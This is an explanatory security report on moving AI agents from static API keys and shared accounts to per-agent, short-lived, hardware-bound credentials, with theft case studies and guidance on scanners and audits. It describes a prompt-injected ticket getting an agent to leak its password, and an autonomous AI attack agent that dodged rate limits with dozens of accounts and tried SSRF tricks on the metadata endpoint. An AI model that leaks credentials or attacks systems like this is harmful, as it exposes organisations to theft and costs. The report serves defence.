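# Replacing static API keys and shared service accounts for AI agents with per-agent, hardware-bound credentials

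## What credentials AI agents use, and why static keys are being withdrawn

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often without a person approving each step. To log in to other services, it needs credentials, which are secrets or signed documents that a service checks before granting access. Many organisations give agents the same kinds of credentials they have long given to ordinary software. Some are static API keys, which are secret strings that grant access to a service until someone revokes them. Others are passwords to service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person and which several programs often share.

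In 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) both advised against using static API keys and shared service accounts for AI agents. They recommend giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials instead. Anthropic also recommends cryptographic keys that cannot leave the hardware holding them, though not for everyone.

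### One agent and its credentials

Even a simple agent that handles support requests for an online shop may need five credentials. It runs on a rented cloud machine, reads new tickets, looks up the customer's order in a database, sends the ticket and the order to a language model, and posts a draft reply.

| Service | What the agent does there | Usual credential |
|---|---|---|
| Ticketing system | Reads tickets, posts drafts | Static API key, sometimes created under an employee's account |
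| Database | Looks up orders | Service-account password, often the one other programs use |
| Model provider | Sends text, receives the model's output | Static API key |
| Cloud platform | Reads files, fetches stored secrets | Static access key, or temporary credentials from the platform |
| The company's identity provider | Obtains tokens for internal tools | A client ID and a static client secret |

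The client secret in the last row is easy to overlook. An identity provider is a system that confirms the identity of a person or program by issuing signed tokens or certificates. According to Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026), agents and tools on the company's OpenShift platform register with such a provider and authenticate with a static ID and secret before receiving tokens. The secret remains valid after the tokens expire. Someone who inspects only the network traffic will see tokens and may wrongly conclude that the static credentials are gone. Red Hat adds that tools further down the chain sometimes rely on shared API tokens with broad access.

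Real agents often need more than five. In Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, one instruction from a person can start several tasks, and each may need access to databases, source control, logs, ticketing systems and documents. That access has to last as long as the task, and ideally no longer.

Okta's *Securing agentic AI* reports that 75% of security applications connecting to Microsoft Copilot used static API keys, while 5% used OAuth 2.0, the standard protocol for obtaining short-lived tokens. Okta sells identity software and the sample covers one kind of application, so the figures show that static keys are common, but not how common they are among AI agents in general.

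### Authentication, keys and tokens

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. When the support agent connects to the database, the password authenticates it, and a separate set of permissions lets it read the orders table and should stop it from deleting anything. An organisation can get one of these right and still get the other wrong.

A bearer credential works for anyone who has a copy of it. Passwords and API keys are bearer credentials because the caller authenticates by sending the secret itself.

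Public-key cryptography lets a caller authenticate without handing over a secret. Software or a chip generates two mathematically related keys. The owner keeps the private key and may give the public key to anyone. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. If the message contains a value that the service has just chosen at random, a valid signature shows that the caller holds the private key at that moment, which is called proof of possession. An eavesdropper who records the signature cannot use it to answer the next random value.

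A public key is a long number that doesn't by itself identify its owner. A certificate is a document that links the key to a particular person, machine or program, and it is signed by an authority that the service trusts. Certificates usually use the X.509 format. In mutual TLS, the agent and the service each present a certificate when they open an encrypted connection, so each knows the other's identity.

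A token is smaller and usually more temporary. It typically contains the holder's identity and permissions, the service that should accept it, and its expiry time. The identity provider normally signs the token, which causes confusion because the signature proves that the provider issued the token but not who is presenting it. Most tokens are therefore still bearer credentials.

### Three faults and three remedies

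Suppose the shop keeps the support agent's database password in a configuration file. Anyone who reads the file can copy the password, and the database cannot distinguish the copy from the original. In NIST's post *Back to the Future* (dated 27 August by Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that static API keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity, and that people leave them unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. An agent can also expose the password through prompt injection, an attack that ordinary software does not face. Strangers write the tickets that the support agent reads, and one of them could include instructions to the model. If the agent can read its own configuration file, such a ticket might get it to paste the password into a reply.

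Hardware binding prevents an agent's private key from being copied. A security chip creates the key, signs with it on request and does not release it, so no file contains a usable key to steal. An intruder who controls the machine may still be able to request signatures, but only until they lose access.

The password also doesn't expire. A copy taken in March still works in November unless the shop has changed the password. Changing a shared password means updating every program that uses it at about the same time, which gives the shop a reason to delay. A short-lived token expires automatically, after which a copy found in an old log no longer works. Fisher and Galluzzo observe that teams commonly deploy short-lived agents, but that not all teams realise the credentials should be equally short-lived.

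Shared accounts also make it hard to establish which agent did what. If five agents share one service account and one deletes rows from the orders table, the log shows only the account, not the agent responsible. The shop also can't block one agent without cutting off the other four. Lending an agent an employee's login is worse in one respect, because the log then shows the name of an employee who may have done nothing. NIST highlights financial transactions and the sharing of health information as cases where an organisation must be able to prove who acted. It proposes giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding them to the identity of the user or system operating the agent.

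Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* calls a secret shared if more than one user knows it or it is stored in more than one place. By that definition, a key that only one agent uses is still shared if it is in both a configuration file and a team wiki.

Per-agent credentials, short lifetimes and hardware-bound keys each solve a different problem. Ten agents that sign with the same chip-held key can't be told apart, just as if they shared a password. A separate API key for each agent distinguishes them, but each key works until someone revokes it. A thief who copies a ten-minute token can use it until it expires.

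Excessive permission is a separate problem that remains with all three. API keys tend to give access to an entire service, and NIST warns that moving to modern protocols does not automatically narrow what a caller may do. Fisher and Galluzzo add that even an agent with strict limits may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain further access. An organisation's own agents, as well as thieves, may therefore misuse a forgotten key.

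### Who recommends the change

Anthropic published its general security advice, *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*, on 10 April 2026, the week it announced a project to use its Claude Mythos Preview model for cyber defence. Anthropic argues that models now find and exploit weaknesses quickly and cheaply, and that static keys, credentials embedded in code and shared service-account passwords will be among the first things attackers find. It recommends replacing them with short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens from an identity provider. It also recommends that every workload have its own cryptographic identity and that each service accept only the callers named in its policy. Anthropic says stolen credentials alone should never be enough to gain access, and even calls between production services should rely on hardware identity. It acknowledges that the full programme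 takes years, and suggests starting by moving the most widely shared credential into a managed secrets store and changing it.

Anthropic now offers an alternative to the static key for calls to its models. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes how a program presents the identity its cloud platform has already given it and receives a short-lived credential in return. Enterprise DNA (2026) gives 17 June 2026 as the date of general release. With this method, the support agent would no longer need the model provider's key listed in the table.

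The guide that Anthropic announced on 27 May 2026 applies zero trust to AI agents. Zero trust is the principle that a service should verify every request, wherever it comes from, and assume that an intruder is already inside. The guide grades controls in three tiers, but sources differ on their names. Anthropic's announcement, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. The guide itself almost certainly calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) quotes a sentence from it predicting that the Advanced tier will become "Enterprise standard" and Enterprise will become Foundation, which makes no sense under the announcement's names. Resilient Cyber and IDSA's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* use the same names as Pomerium.

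Checking the original is awkward. jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents* reports that the freely downloadable PDF contains 8 of the guide's 34 pages and stops before the tier tables. Pomerium's account of the tiers, as they apply to agent identity, comes to this:

| Tier in the guide | Intended for | Agent identity and service authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Small teams and early deployments | Cryptographic identity for each agent; short-lived tokens |
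| Enterprise | Most organisations | X.509 certificates, managed from issue to expiry; mutual TLS |
| Advanced | Regulated industries, national security, other high-stakes uses | Identity held in a security chip or module; attestation |

Attestation is signed evidence of which hardware or software holds a key or runs a program. The chip in the last row is usually a trusted platform module (TPM), which is part of the machine. The module is usually a hardware security module (HSM), a separate device built to protect keys.

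Hardware binding thus belongs to the highest tier. The tier names are confusing, so a supplier who promises "Advanced" security could mean the middle tier of the announcement or the top tier of the guide. Black & White Path's *Anthropic’s “Zero Trust for AI Agents” Ebook* also places hardware-bound credentials at the top, and lists them again in the guide's workflow for protecting agent credentials. Static keys fail even the lowest tier, according to both Pomerium and ForkLog's *Anthropic Advocates Zero Trust Approach for AI Agent Security*. Changing the keys regularly does not make them acceptable, since the guide treats that practice as a known gap, according to Pomerium.

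The guide's minimum is less strict than Anthropic's April advice that calls between production services should rely on hardware identity. An organisation that gives each agent its own identity and short-lived tokens, and keeps the private keys in ordinary files, meets the minimum but not the April advice. The guide's grading looks like the more realistic standard for most organisations today, though Anthropic expects the tiers to change.

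NIST supports separate identities for agents and short-lived credentials, but has taken no comparable position on hardware. Fisher and Galluzzo mention hardware roots of trust once, saying that many people expect cloud deployments to make them easier. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project under NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to demonstrate identity standards on agents. Among other questions, NIST asked the public whether organisations should tie agent identities to specific hardware.

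*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice of a conference session on 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI"), summarizes the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. A draft project description has yet to be published, so it makes sense to start without waiting for the NCCoE's worked example.

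NIST's more detailed work on tokens is also unfinished. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (NIST IR 8587; Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) makes recommendations for federal agencies and cloud providers. The comment period ran from 22 December 2025 to 30 January 2026, and the document was still described as a draft in the August post. Enterprise Security Tech reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies have recommended treating every agent as a distinct identity with tightly scoped privileges.

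### Hard barrier or tedium

In its guide, Anthropic tests any security control by asking whether it makes an attack impossible or just tedious, and its advice on credentials follows from this test. Its examples of controls that rely on tedium are extra hops between machines, rate limits, non-standard network ports and login codes sent by text message. A human intruder may get bored or run out of working hours, but software can keep working through the tedious steps. Anthropic therefore prefers controls that would hold against unlimited patience: hardware-bound credentials, expiring tokens and the absence of a network path.

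Moving the support agent's password to an obscure folder fails the test in Anthropic's guide, and so does changing it once a year. A key inside a chip passes as far as copying goes. Expiring tokens are less clear-cut than Anthropic's list suggests. An attacker can't use an expired token, but anyone with a copy of a live one can use it. For that reason, Hardt (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* that the guide's own baseline fails its test.

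*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, an essay on the guide, questions the premise of unlimited patience because running an AI model costs money. Its author regularly hits usage limits in experiments with Claude Code and notes that attackers have budgets too, but concedes that Anthropic's assumption is probably true enough for now. The essay also faults the guide for naming no authors or sources and for getting the history of zero trust wrong, though it rates the guide's security content as competent.

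The budget objection has some force where every attempt takes the attacker more effort. A rate limit that stretches an attack from an hour to a month may make it not worth finishing, and an organisation would be foolish to remove such limits just because they fail a strict test. With static keys, however, the attacker only has to search code or logs once, and any key found there works without further effort until someone revokes it.

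## How static keys and shared passwords are stolen and used

Keys tend to end up in several places, which makes them easier for a thief to find. A developer may save a key in the code while testing the agent. The production server loads it when the agent starts, a log may record it, and a supplier may store it to make calls on the customer's behalf. A thief needs only one of these copies and may never touch the agent. The agent can also leak a secret if someone gets it to fetch one it has no reason to read.

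### Public code and published packages

Developers sometimes publish code with a working key in it. Even if they delete the key later, Git, the software most teams use to track changes to code, keeps the earlier versions that contain it. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, searched code repositories, Git history, public datasets, container images and build logs for keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform. It found 431,875 AWS secrets, which came to 64,024 distinct keys from more than 50,000 accounts, according to GajShield's *Hundreds of leaked AWS keys give full control over corporate accounts*.

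Truffle then tested the keys for which it had the complete credential. On 10 August 2026, 88% of those still worked. More than 9,300 keys that had become public in the past four years were still valid. The 88% doesn't apply to all 64,024 keys, since Truffle could recheck only some of them (about 10,600, if the two figures describe the same group). But even if none of the others worked, about one leaked key in seven would still give access to an account.

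Keys can also be exposed through published packages, the ready-made code that developers download and build on. A developer may leave a key in a package by mistake, or an attacker may add malicious code that steals keys from everyone who installs the package. Google's threat researchers attribute a series of these attacks to a criminal group called TeamPCP, which has targeted the package libraries npm and PyPI and the container library Docker Hub.

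The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes TeamPCP's current tool, DUSTMAKER. It runs mainly in build pipelines, the automated systems that test and release code, where it collects credentials. It also tampers with the workspaces of AI coding assistants. TeamPCP sells what it steals, or works with ransomware and extortion groups. An organisation can therefore lose its keys through a package someone else wrote, even if its own code has never contained a key.

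### React2Keys: secrets on a breached server

Programs commonly receive secrets through environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Keeping keys there instead of in the code prevents the kind of leak that Truffle Security looked for, but it doesn't protect them from an intruder who can run code inside the program. In November 2026, one attacker ran code this way on more than 19,000 servers.

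CloudSEK, which sells monitoring of companies' internet-facing systems, discovered the campaign and named it React2Keys. Its researchers got into the attacker's infrastructure and recovered a toolkit of more than 900,000 files and a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) dates the main run to 9–19 November. The attacker used React2Shell, a flaw in software behind many websites built with the Next.js framework. The flaw, which had been public for about a year by then, lets an attacker run code on an unpatched server with one request, without logging in.

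The attacker found servers through Certificate Transparency logs, the public records of newly issued web certificates. Domain owners use these logs to spot certificates issued to impostors, but the logs also reveal new websites. The attacker's software checked six logs every three minutes, tested whether each new site ran Next.js, and attacked if it did. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) notes that a new site could be in the queue within minutes. CloudSEK found no focus on any industry or region, so small or obscure sites were also at risk.

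On each server, the attacker's code read the environment variables, configuration files and cloud credential files. It also took SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines, and the service-account tokens that the container system Kubernetes gives to programs. It used what it found to connect to the victims' databases, copy code repositories with their full history, and search the rest of an organisation's code with a stolen GitHub token.

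In one case, an attacker used a single credential for a secrets manager to steal every secret stored in it. Anyone following Anthropic's advice to start with a managed secrets store should therefore let each program read only the secrets it needs.

The attacker took temporary credentials as well as static keys. A cloud machine has a metadata endpoint, a local address from which programs fetch the machine's short-lived credentials. An intruder's code running on the machine can usually fetch them too, and React2Keys collected AWS and Azure credentials this way. An organisation that had removed every static key from its server would still have lost these credentials, but the loss would have been smaller because they would soon have expired.

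CloudSEK's *React2Keys* counts more than 50,000 stolen credentials, more than 19,000 victims and more than 400 affected organisations. The "victims" are probably machines, which would explain why they outnumber the organisations. ThreatRoundup reads the figure this way, as does Fadilpašić (2026) in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*. The number of organisations is probably a minimum, since it is often hard to tell who owns a server. All the press coverage relies on CloudSEK's counts, and CloudSEK sells protection against this sort of attack, but its researchers worked from the attacker's own files, which are better evidence than most cybercrime estimates have.

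#### Testing the keys

The attacker's software estimated each secret's monetary value and tested the most valuable first. It tried AI keys at about ten model providers. It also stole login tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran models at the victims' expense. Some stolen AWS accounts lacked access to Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for renting AI models. For those, a script used the stolen credentials to fill in the access request form. The attacker also used stolen cloud accounts to scan for more servers, so the victims paid for part of the campaign.

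#### Why patching was not enough

Installing the patch stops the attacker from using React2Shell again but doesn't cancel the stolen keys. The attacker had also added its own SSH key to the list of keys that a breached server accepts. That let it log back in after the patch, and it could then presumably have fetched new temporary credentials to replace the expired ones.

ThreatRoundup and IntelFusions therefore advise owners to do several things after patching:

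- Remove any SSH key that nobody recognises.
- Change every secret the server could read, including those it could reach in a secrets manager.
- Check cloud and AI accounts for unfamiliar users and unexplained usage. ThreatRoundup suggests going back to 9 November when looking at bills.

Where programs share a password, this work extends to servers that the attacker never breached.

An earlier campaign that used the same flaw gives an idea of what such servers contain. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* counted the secrets taken from 766 breached machines (Talos is the research arm of Cisco, which sells security products):

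| Secret | Share of breached machines |
|---|---|
| Database credentials | 91.5% |
| SSH private keys | 78.2% |
| AWS credentials | 25.6% |
| Live keys for the payment service Stripe | 11.4% |
| GitHub tokens | 8.6% |

An organisation that replaced only its cloud keys would have left most of these secrets where they were.

### Dragos's planted keys: secrets in prompts

An agent generally includes what it has just read in its next prompt to the model. If the support agent opens a log or a ticket that contains a password, the password goes to the model provider. It may also pass through other companies on the way, such as OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards customers' requests to many model providers.

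Dragos, which sells security software for industrial systems, tested whether anyone along the way was reading the prompts. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the company seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, which are secrets with no legitimate use. Any attempt to use one means somebody has read it.

Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained its own web links and credentials, so Dragos could trace any use of them to the exact prompt, model, route and privacy setting, as KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains. The AWS keys were real, but they belonged to empty accounts where Dragos logged every action. The prompts also contained image links that revealed the address of any system that fetched them. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way and found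 systems it could not identify on several hundred of them.

#### Three breached providers

Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew about it. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, the attacker stole every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, along with a couple of hundred AWS keys. Some of those keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. If so, a promise not to store prompts could not have protected the keys.

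The attacker tested some of the planted keys within hours. It then searched the accounts for stored files and more secrets, tried to enable AI models in Bedrock, and tried to create new users to keep its access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the planted keys were used to make tens of thousands of AWS calls, though the accounts, unlike real ones, held nothing to steal.

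#### Resellers and a model developer

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI models, sellers offered the lowest prices, turned on request logging and read the prompts they received. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes one person in France, on a home internet connection, who took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. The same person also tested several of the AWS keys. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a router that was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers.

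Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The lab opened links from about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention, a setting that is supposed to stop the provider from storing the prompt. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of the prompts, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

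#### What the experiment can show

Logging in with a planted key is strong evidence of theft, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason to do it. An opened link is weaker evidence, because an automated security scanner might have opened it. The Chinese developer MiniMax gave this kind of explanation in a 24 November notice responding to OpenRouter's findings. It said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and visited some of them, and that it had found no sign of prompts or responses reaching outsiders. The chat message is harder to attribute to a scanner, although Dragos has not said which lab was involved.

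The experiment doesn't show how often real customers lose keys. Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied real requests too, but nobody has published a count.

OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It has not named the providers, and they may not be the three that Dragos found. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, went further than most. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), it told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed and to revoke it. That seems the right rule for any key that has appeared in a prompt at an affected provider, whatever the privacy setting.

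### Suppliers that store customers' keys

A supplier that stores its customers' keys can lose all of them in one breach. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, offers an optional hosted service called Console. A team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in Console, which then calls the provider for its members without showing them the key. This is a sensible way to keep the key off their laptops, but it also puts many companies' keys in one place.

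On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder reached an old OpenCode system and may have exposed some customers' API keys. OpenCode told the affected customers, 1.4% of Console users, to revoke their keys. It has not said how many people that is or confirmed that anyone used a key. However, several users quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) say they were charged for usage that wasn't theirs, in amounts from about €200 to $1,700.

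Deleting a stolen key from Console removes only Console's copy, and the key still works until the customer revokes it at the provider. A spending limit also has to be set at the provider, because a thief calls the provider directly and bypasses any limit set in Console. Keys saved only in OpenCode's desktop or command-line programs were not part of the breach, because those programs store them on the user's own machine.

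By early November, three more suppliers to software developers had disclosed breaches: WorkOS (login software), Northflank (application hosting) and Trigger.dev (background tasks). *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) connects them to a wider pattern of hackers stealing AI access tokens and using AI tools to speed up their attacks. An organisation that gives its key to a supplier relies on all of that supplier's systems, including old and half-forgotten ones.

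### The attack on Perplexity: tricking a service into fetching a secret

Many agents can open web links, and a cloud machine's metadata endpoint has an address just as a website does. If an agent opens any link it receives, an attacker can send it that address and may get back the machine's credentials, which nobody meant the agent to use.

This technique, called server-side request forgery, is older than AI agents. Google Cloud describes how a group called UNC2903 used it to steal temporary AWS keys by exploiting a flaw catalogued in 2021. The group got a web application to request a page from a server the group controlled, which redirected the application to the metadata endpoint.

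In December 2026, the AI search company Perplexity disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had tried the same thing on its systems for about two weeks in late October and early November. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), the agent was looking for AWS credentials or service tokens it could use to run two of the newest AI models through Bedrock. It ran on CAIRN, an openly available security testing tool, with almost no human involvement.

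The agent guessed 28,000 API addresses and made 3,681 lookups in Amazon's file storage, looking for the kinds of files where developers keep keys. It also tested whether Perplexity's link-fetching features would open the metadata endpoint. In one burst it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. When an account reached its rate limit, the agent signed up for another. It used more than 40 accounts, and the full extent of the probing wasn't visible from any single one. It also used about 290 proxies, which hid where the requests came from.

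Perplexity's software checks a link's real destination at the moment it connects, and it refuses internal addresses. The agent tried writing an internal address in other formats, going through redirects, and using a domain that pointed somewhere harmless during the first check and somewhere internal afterwards. None of these attempts got it any credentials. The domain trick works on software that checks a link first and connects later, but it failed here because the check and the connection happened together.

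The attack is a good test of Anthropic's distinction between hard barriers and merely tedious ones. The agent got past the rate limits by using new accounts, but the address check stopped it every time. These details come from Perplexity, which had reason to present its defences well and says its own product, Perplexity Computer, was the first to flag the attack.

Attacks on two other companies, which the reports do not name, did obtain cloud credentials. Investigators found workspaces for these attacks on an exposed server that the attacker had been using. The server held more than 10,000 files, including scripts and material taken from targets. Besides fetching links, the agent searched public repositories and their old versions, unpacked published packages, and looked through secret stores and the connectors that link AI models to other tools. Because an attacker like this can try several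 routes, closing only the most obvious leak may not help much.

### What thieves do with the keys, and how soon

A stolen key to an AI model is valuable even if it gives no access to data, because the thief can run expensive models and leave the owner with the bill. This is known as LLM-jacking, and the React2Keys attacker did it with stolen Claude Code logins. The Hacker News reports that thieves also sell AI keys and tokens on criminal markets.

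Some of the demand for stolen keys comes from distillation, in which a developer collects huge numbers of a model's answers to train a rival model. Model providers try to block this, so distillers need accounts that can't be traced to them. Anthropic said in September that the labs behind such campaigns use networks of fake accounts, set up with stolen credit cards, logins and API keys. OpenCode described its breach as related to a large distillation attack but has not explained how. If that is correct, buyers may want a small company's key even if they have no interest in the company.

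A thief can do more with a cloud key, such as copy data, look for further secrets or run programs. Google has seen attackers take over victims' cloud accounts to run AI workloads. Google also reports that one criminal group used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours.

Attackers can misuse stolen keys very quickly. CyberDesserts' *What happens to AWS credentials exposed on AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a five-day test in May in which researchers left decoy AWS keys on a server set up to look like AI infrastructure. In the only six cases observed, a small sample, attackers tested the keys between 30 and 105 seconds after collecting them. Because timing began when an attacker took the key, the test doesn't show how long an exposed key goes unnoticed. KBY Technologies reports that in Dragos's experiment, attackers tested some keys within hours and used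 secrets from two of the breached providers almost immediately.

Nobody can reliably revoke a key by hand within 105 seconds. A ten-minute token would not have prevented the first misuse in any of the six cases either, but it would have expired by the next morning. Most of the leaked keys that Truffle Security rechecked still worked, some perhaps years after they became public.

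## Finding the existing keys and shared accounts and choosing an order

To find the static keys and shared passwords it needs to replace, an organisation can search its own systems for copies and compare them with each service's record of the keys it has issued. A key that was issued but not found in the search may be on a forgotten server or with a supplier, and a key that was found but doesn't match any issued key may come from an employee's personal account.

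### Searching for copies

| Where to search | What is usually there | What the search misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code and its Git history | Keys that developers saved with the code, including ones they later deleted | Keys that the build process adds afterwards |
| Build systems | Keys that the pipeline uses or puts into programs | Often the values, because many build systems display only a secret's name |
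| Container settings | Keys that a container receives when it starts | Containers that exist only briefly |
| Agent and tool-server configuration files | Keys on servers and developers' laptops | Machines missing from the organisation's own list |
| Secret stores | Keys that somebody stored properly | Copies outside the store |
| Chat, tickets and logs | Keys that people pasted in a hurry or programs recorded | Private messages, and logs past their retention date |

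MCP servers are a newer place to look for keys. These programs follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, and many agents use them to reach other services. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, partly blames setup guides that tell people to put the key directly in the file.

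On a developer's laptop, the files to check include `claude_desktop_config.json` for Claude Desktop, `mcp.json` for the code editor Cursor and `settings.json` for VS Code. In 2025 Okta found that, by default, any user of the machine could read all three. Running the tool server in a container doesn't hide the key either, because the command `docker inspect` can display it. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) also describes MCP servers that copy credentials to logs and caches, where they remain after the task has ended.

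A single secret can have many copies. GitGuardian examined data from 6,943 machines compromised in Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages, and found 294,842 copies of 33,185 secrets, an average of about nine copies each. It also reports that 28% of the incidents it tracks start entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence.

### What secret scanners find and miss

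A secret scanner searches text for strings that match known key formats, and often also flags strings that look random. Its recall is the share of real secrets it finds, and its precision is the share of its alerts that point to real secrets.

Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, ran nine scanners on 818 public repositories whose secrets researchers had labelled by hand. No scanner did well on both measures. These are the results for four of them, counting each distinct secret once for recall:

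| Scanner | Precision | Recall, all secrets | Recall, API keys | Recall, database and server URLs | Recall, passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 75% | 41% | 85% |
| SpectralOps | 1% or less | 67% | 55% | 53% | 55% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 33% | 98% | 17% |
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 75% | 36% | 38% | 67% | 23% |

A shared database password may appear on its own or inside a database URL, so it makes sense to run at least two scanners. TruffleHog's 98% comes from a test with only 66 such URLs, so it is less reassuring than it looks. *AssetHarvester* (2024) tested the same nine scanners on 2,114 database secrets, and none reached 41% recall. The scanner it introduces reached 90% recall and 92% precision by tracing which strings a program passes to its database software.

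Scanners have changed since 2023. The security company Aikido reports that a new filter in Betterleaks, the successor to Gitleaks, has 98.6% recall on one dataset, compared with 70.4% for the older measure of randomness. These figures are for the filter alone and come from a page promoting the tool.

The text around a key also affects whether a scanner finds it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested generated keys in different surroundings, such as a quoted value or a function call. One version of Gitleaks could miss six of the nine key types it normally detects, because it accepted only certain characters after the key. Mishra's own scanner found almost every key in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52% of keys that ended in a hyphen. Before trusting a clean result, it helps to plant a fake key, written the way keys appear in the agents' files,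 and see whether the scanner reports it.

Scanning source code cannot find keys that the build process adds later. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) examined the finished JavaScript that one organisation's web applications sent to visitors, and identified 194 secrets. The best scanner that reads only static text found 36.6% of them, and the best that also examines the running application found 77.8%. All nine scanners tested missed the same 27 secrets. The percentages may not apply to other organisations, but the advice to scan finished packages and container images as well as source code still applies.

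False alarms take time to check. *Argus* (2025) counted 635 false alarms from Gitleaks and 370 from TruffleHog on ten popular repositories. A language model can help separate them from real secrets. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small Llama model that scored 0.985 out of 1 on a measure combining precision and recall. Precision would probably drop in practice, because half of the 3,000 test examples were real secrets and the proportion in raw scanner output is usually much lower. The organisation should run such a model on its own machines, since sending the alerts to an outside provider would put live keys in prompts.

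Some scanners also test whether a key still works, which helps decide what to handle first. But GitGuardian found that relying on this test alone misses 46% of critical secrets, because software can't check them automatically.

### Checking the providers' records

AWS shows the date, region and service of each access key's last use, which may be enough to identify the program using the key. That call may not appear in the activity log, because the log holds management events and AWS classes some uses of its S3 file storage separately, as "data events".

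Google Cloud's *View recent usage for service accounts and keys* describes a similar record with more gaps. The record may omit very recent use, and it doesn't cover calls to Google services outside Google Cloud, such as Workspace. Google Cloud's *Tools to understand service account usage* adds that the record doesn't include use of one type of Cloud Storage key. An account can therefore look idle while an agent uses it every day. Google recommends checking a second set of usage figures, then disabling the account for a while before deleting it, because a new account with the same name wouldn't regain the old one's permissions.

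For Claude, Anthropic's *List API Keys* gives each key's name, status, expiry date and usually its creator, plus a partly hidden version of the key that helps match it to copies found in the scan. It doesn't give a last-used date, but an administrator can work one out from the usage reports in Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, which is now a legacy service with a recommended replacement. One request for daily figures covers at most 31 days, so finding an agent that runs once a quarter takes several requests.

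### Finding every user of a shared credential

A service's log usually contains three clues about who is using a shared account: the network address behind each call, the client program's reported name, and the pattern of calls. To trace the users of a shared database password, an engineer can group a few weeks of connections by address and client name, then match each group to a known agent. If one group connects at 2 a.m. every day and reads only the stock table, it probably belongs to the agent that reorders stock.

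Often this isn't enough to identify the agent. Agents on the same machine or behind the same gateway share an address, and agents built with the same library may give the same client name. Call patterns are less reliable for agents than for ordinary programs because the model may choose different actions each time. The shared account's name doesn't show which agent used it, and Google Cloud warns that its audit logs don't record which application used the account.

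One easy way to look for forgotten users is to give every known agent its own client name and see which connections still lack one. Anyone with the password can use any name, so the names don't prove identity. The test should run long enough to include month-end jobs and other infrequent work.

### A rule for the order

Four questions are enough to rank the credentials:

1. What can the credential reach?
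2. How many places hold a copy?
3. How many agents use it?
4. Does the service accept a better method?

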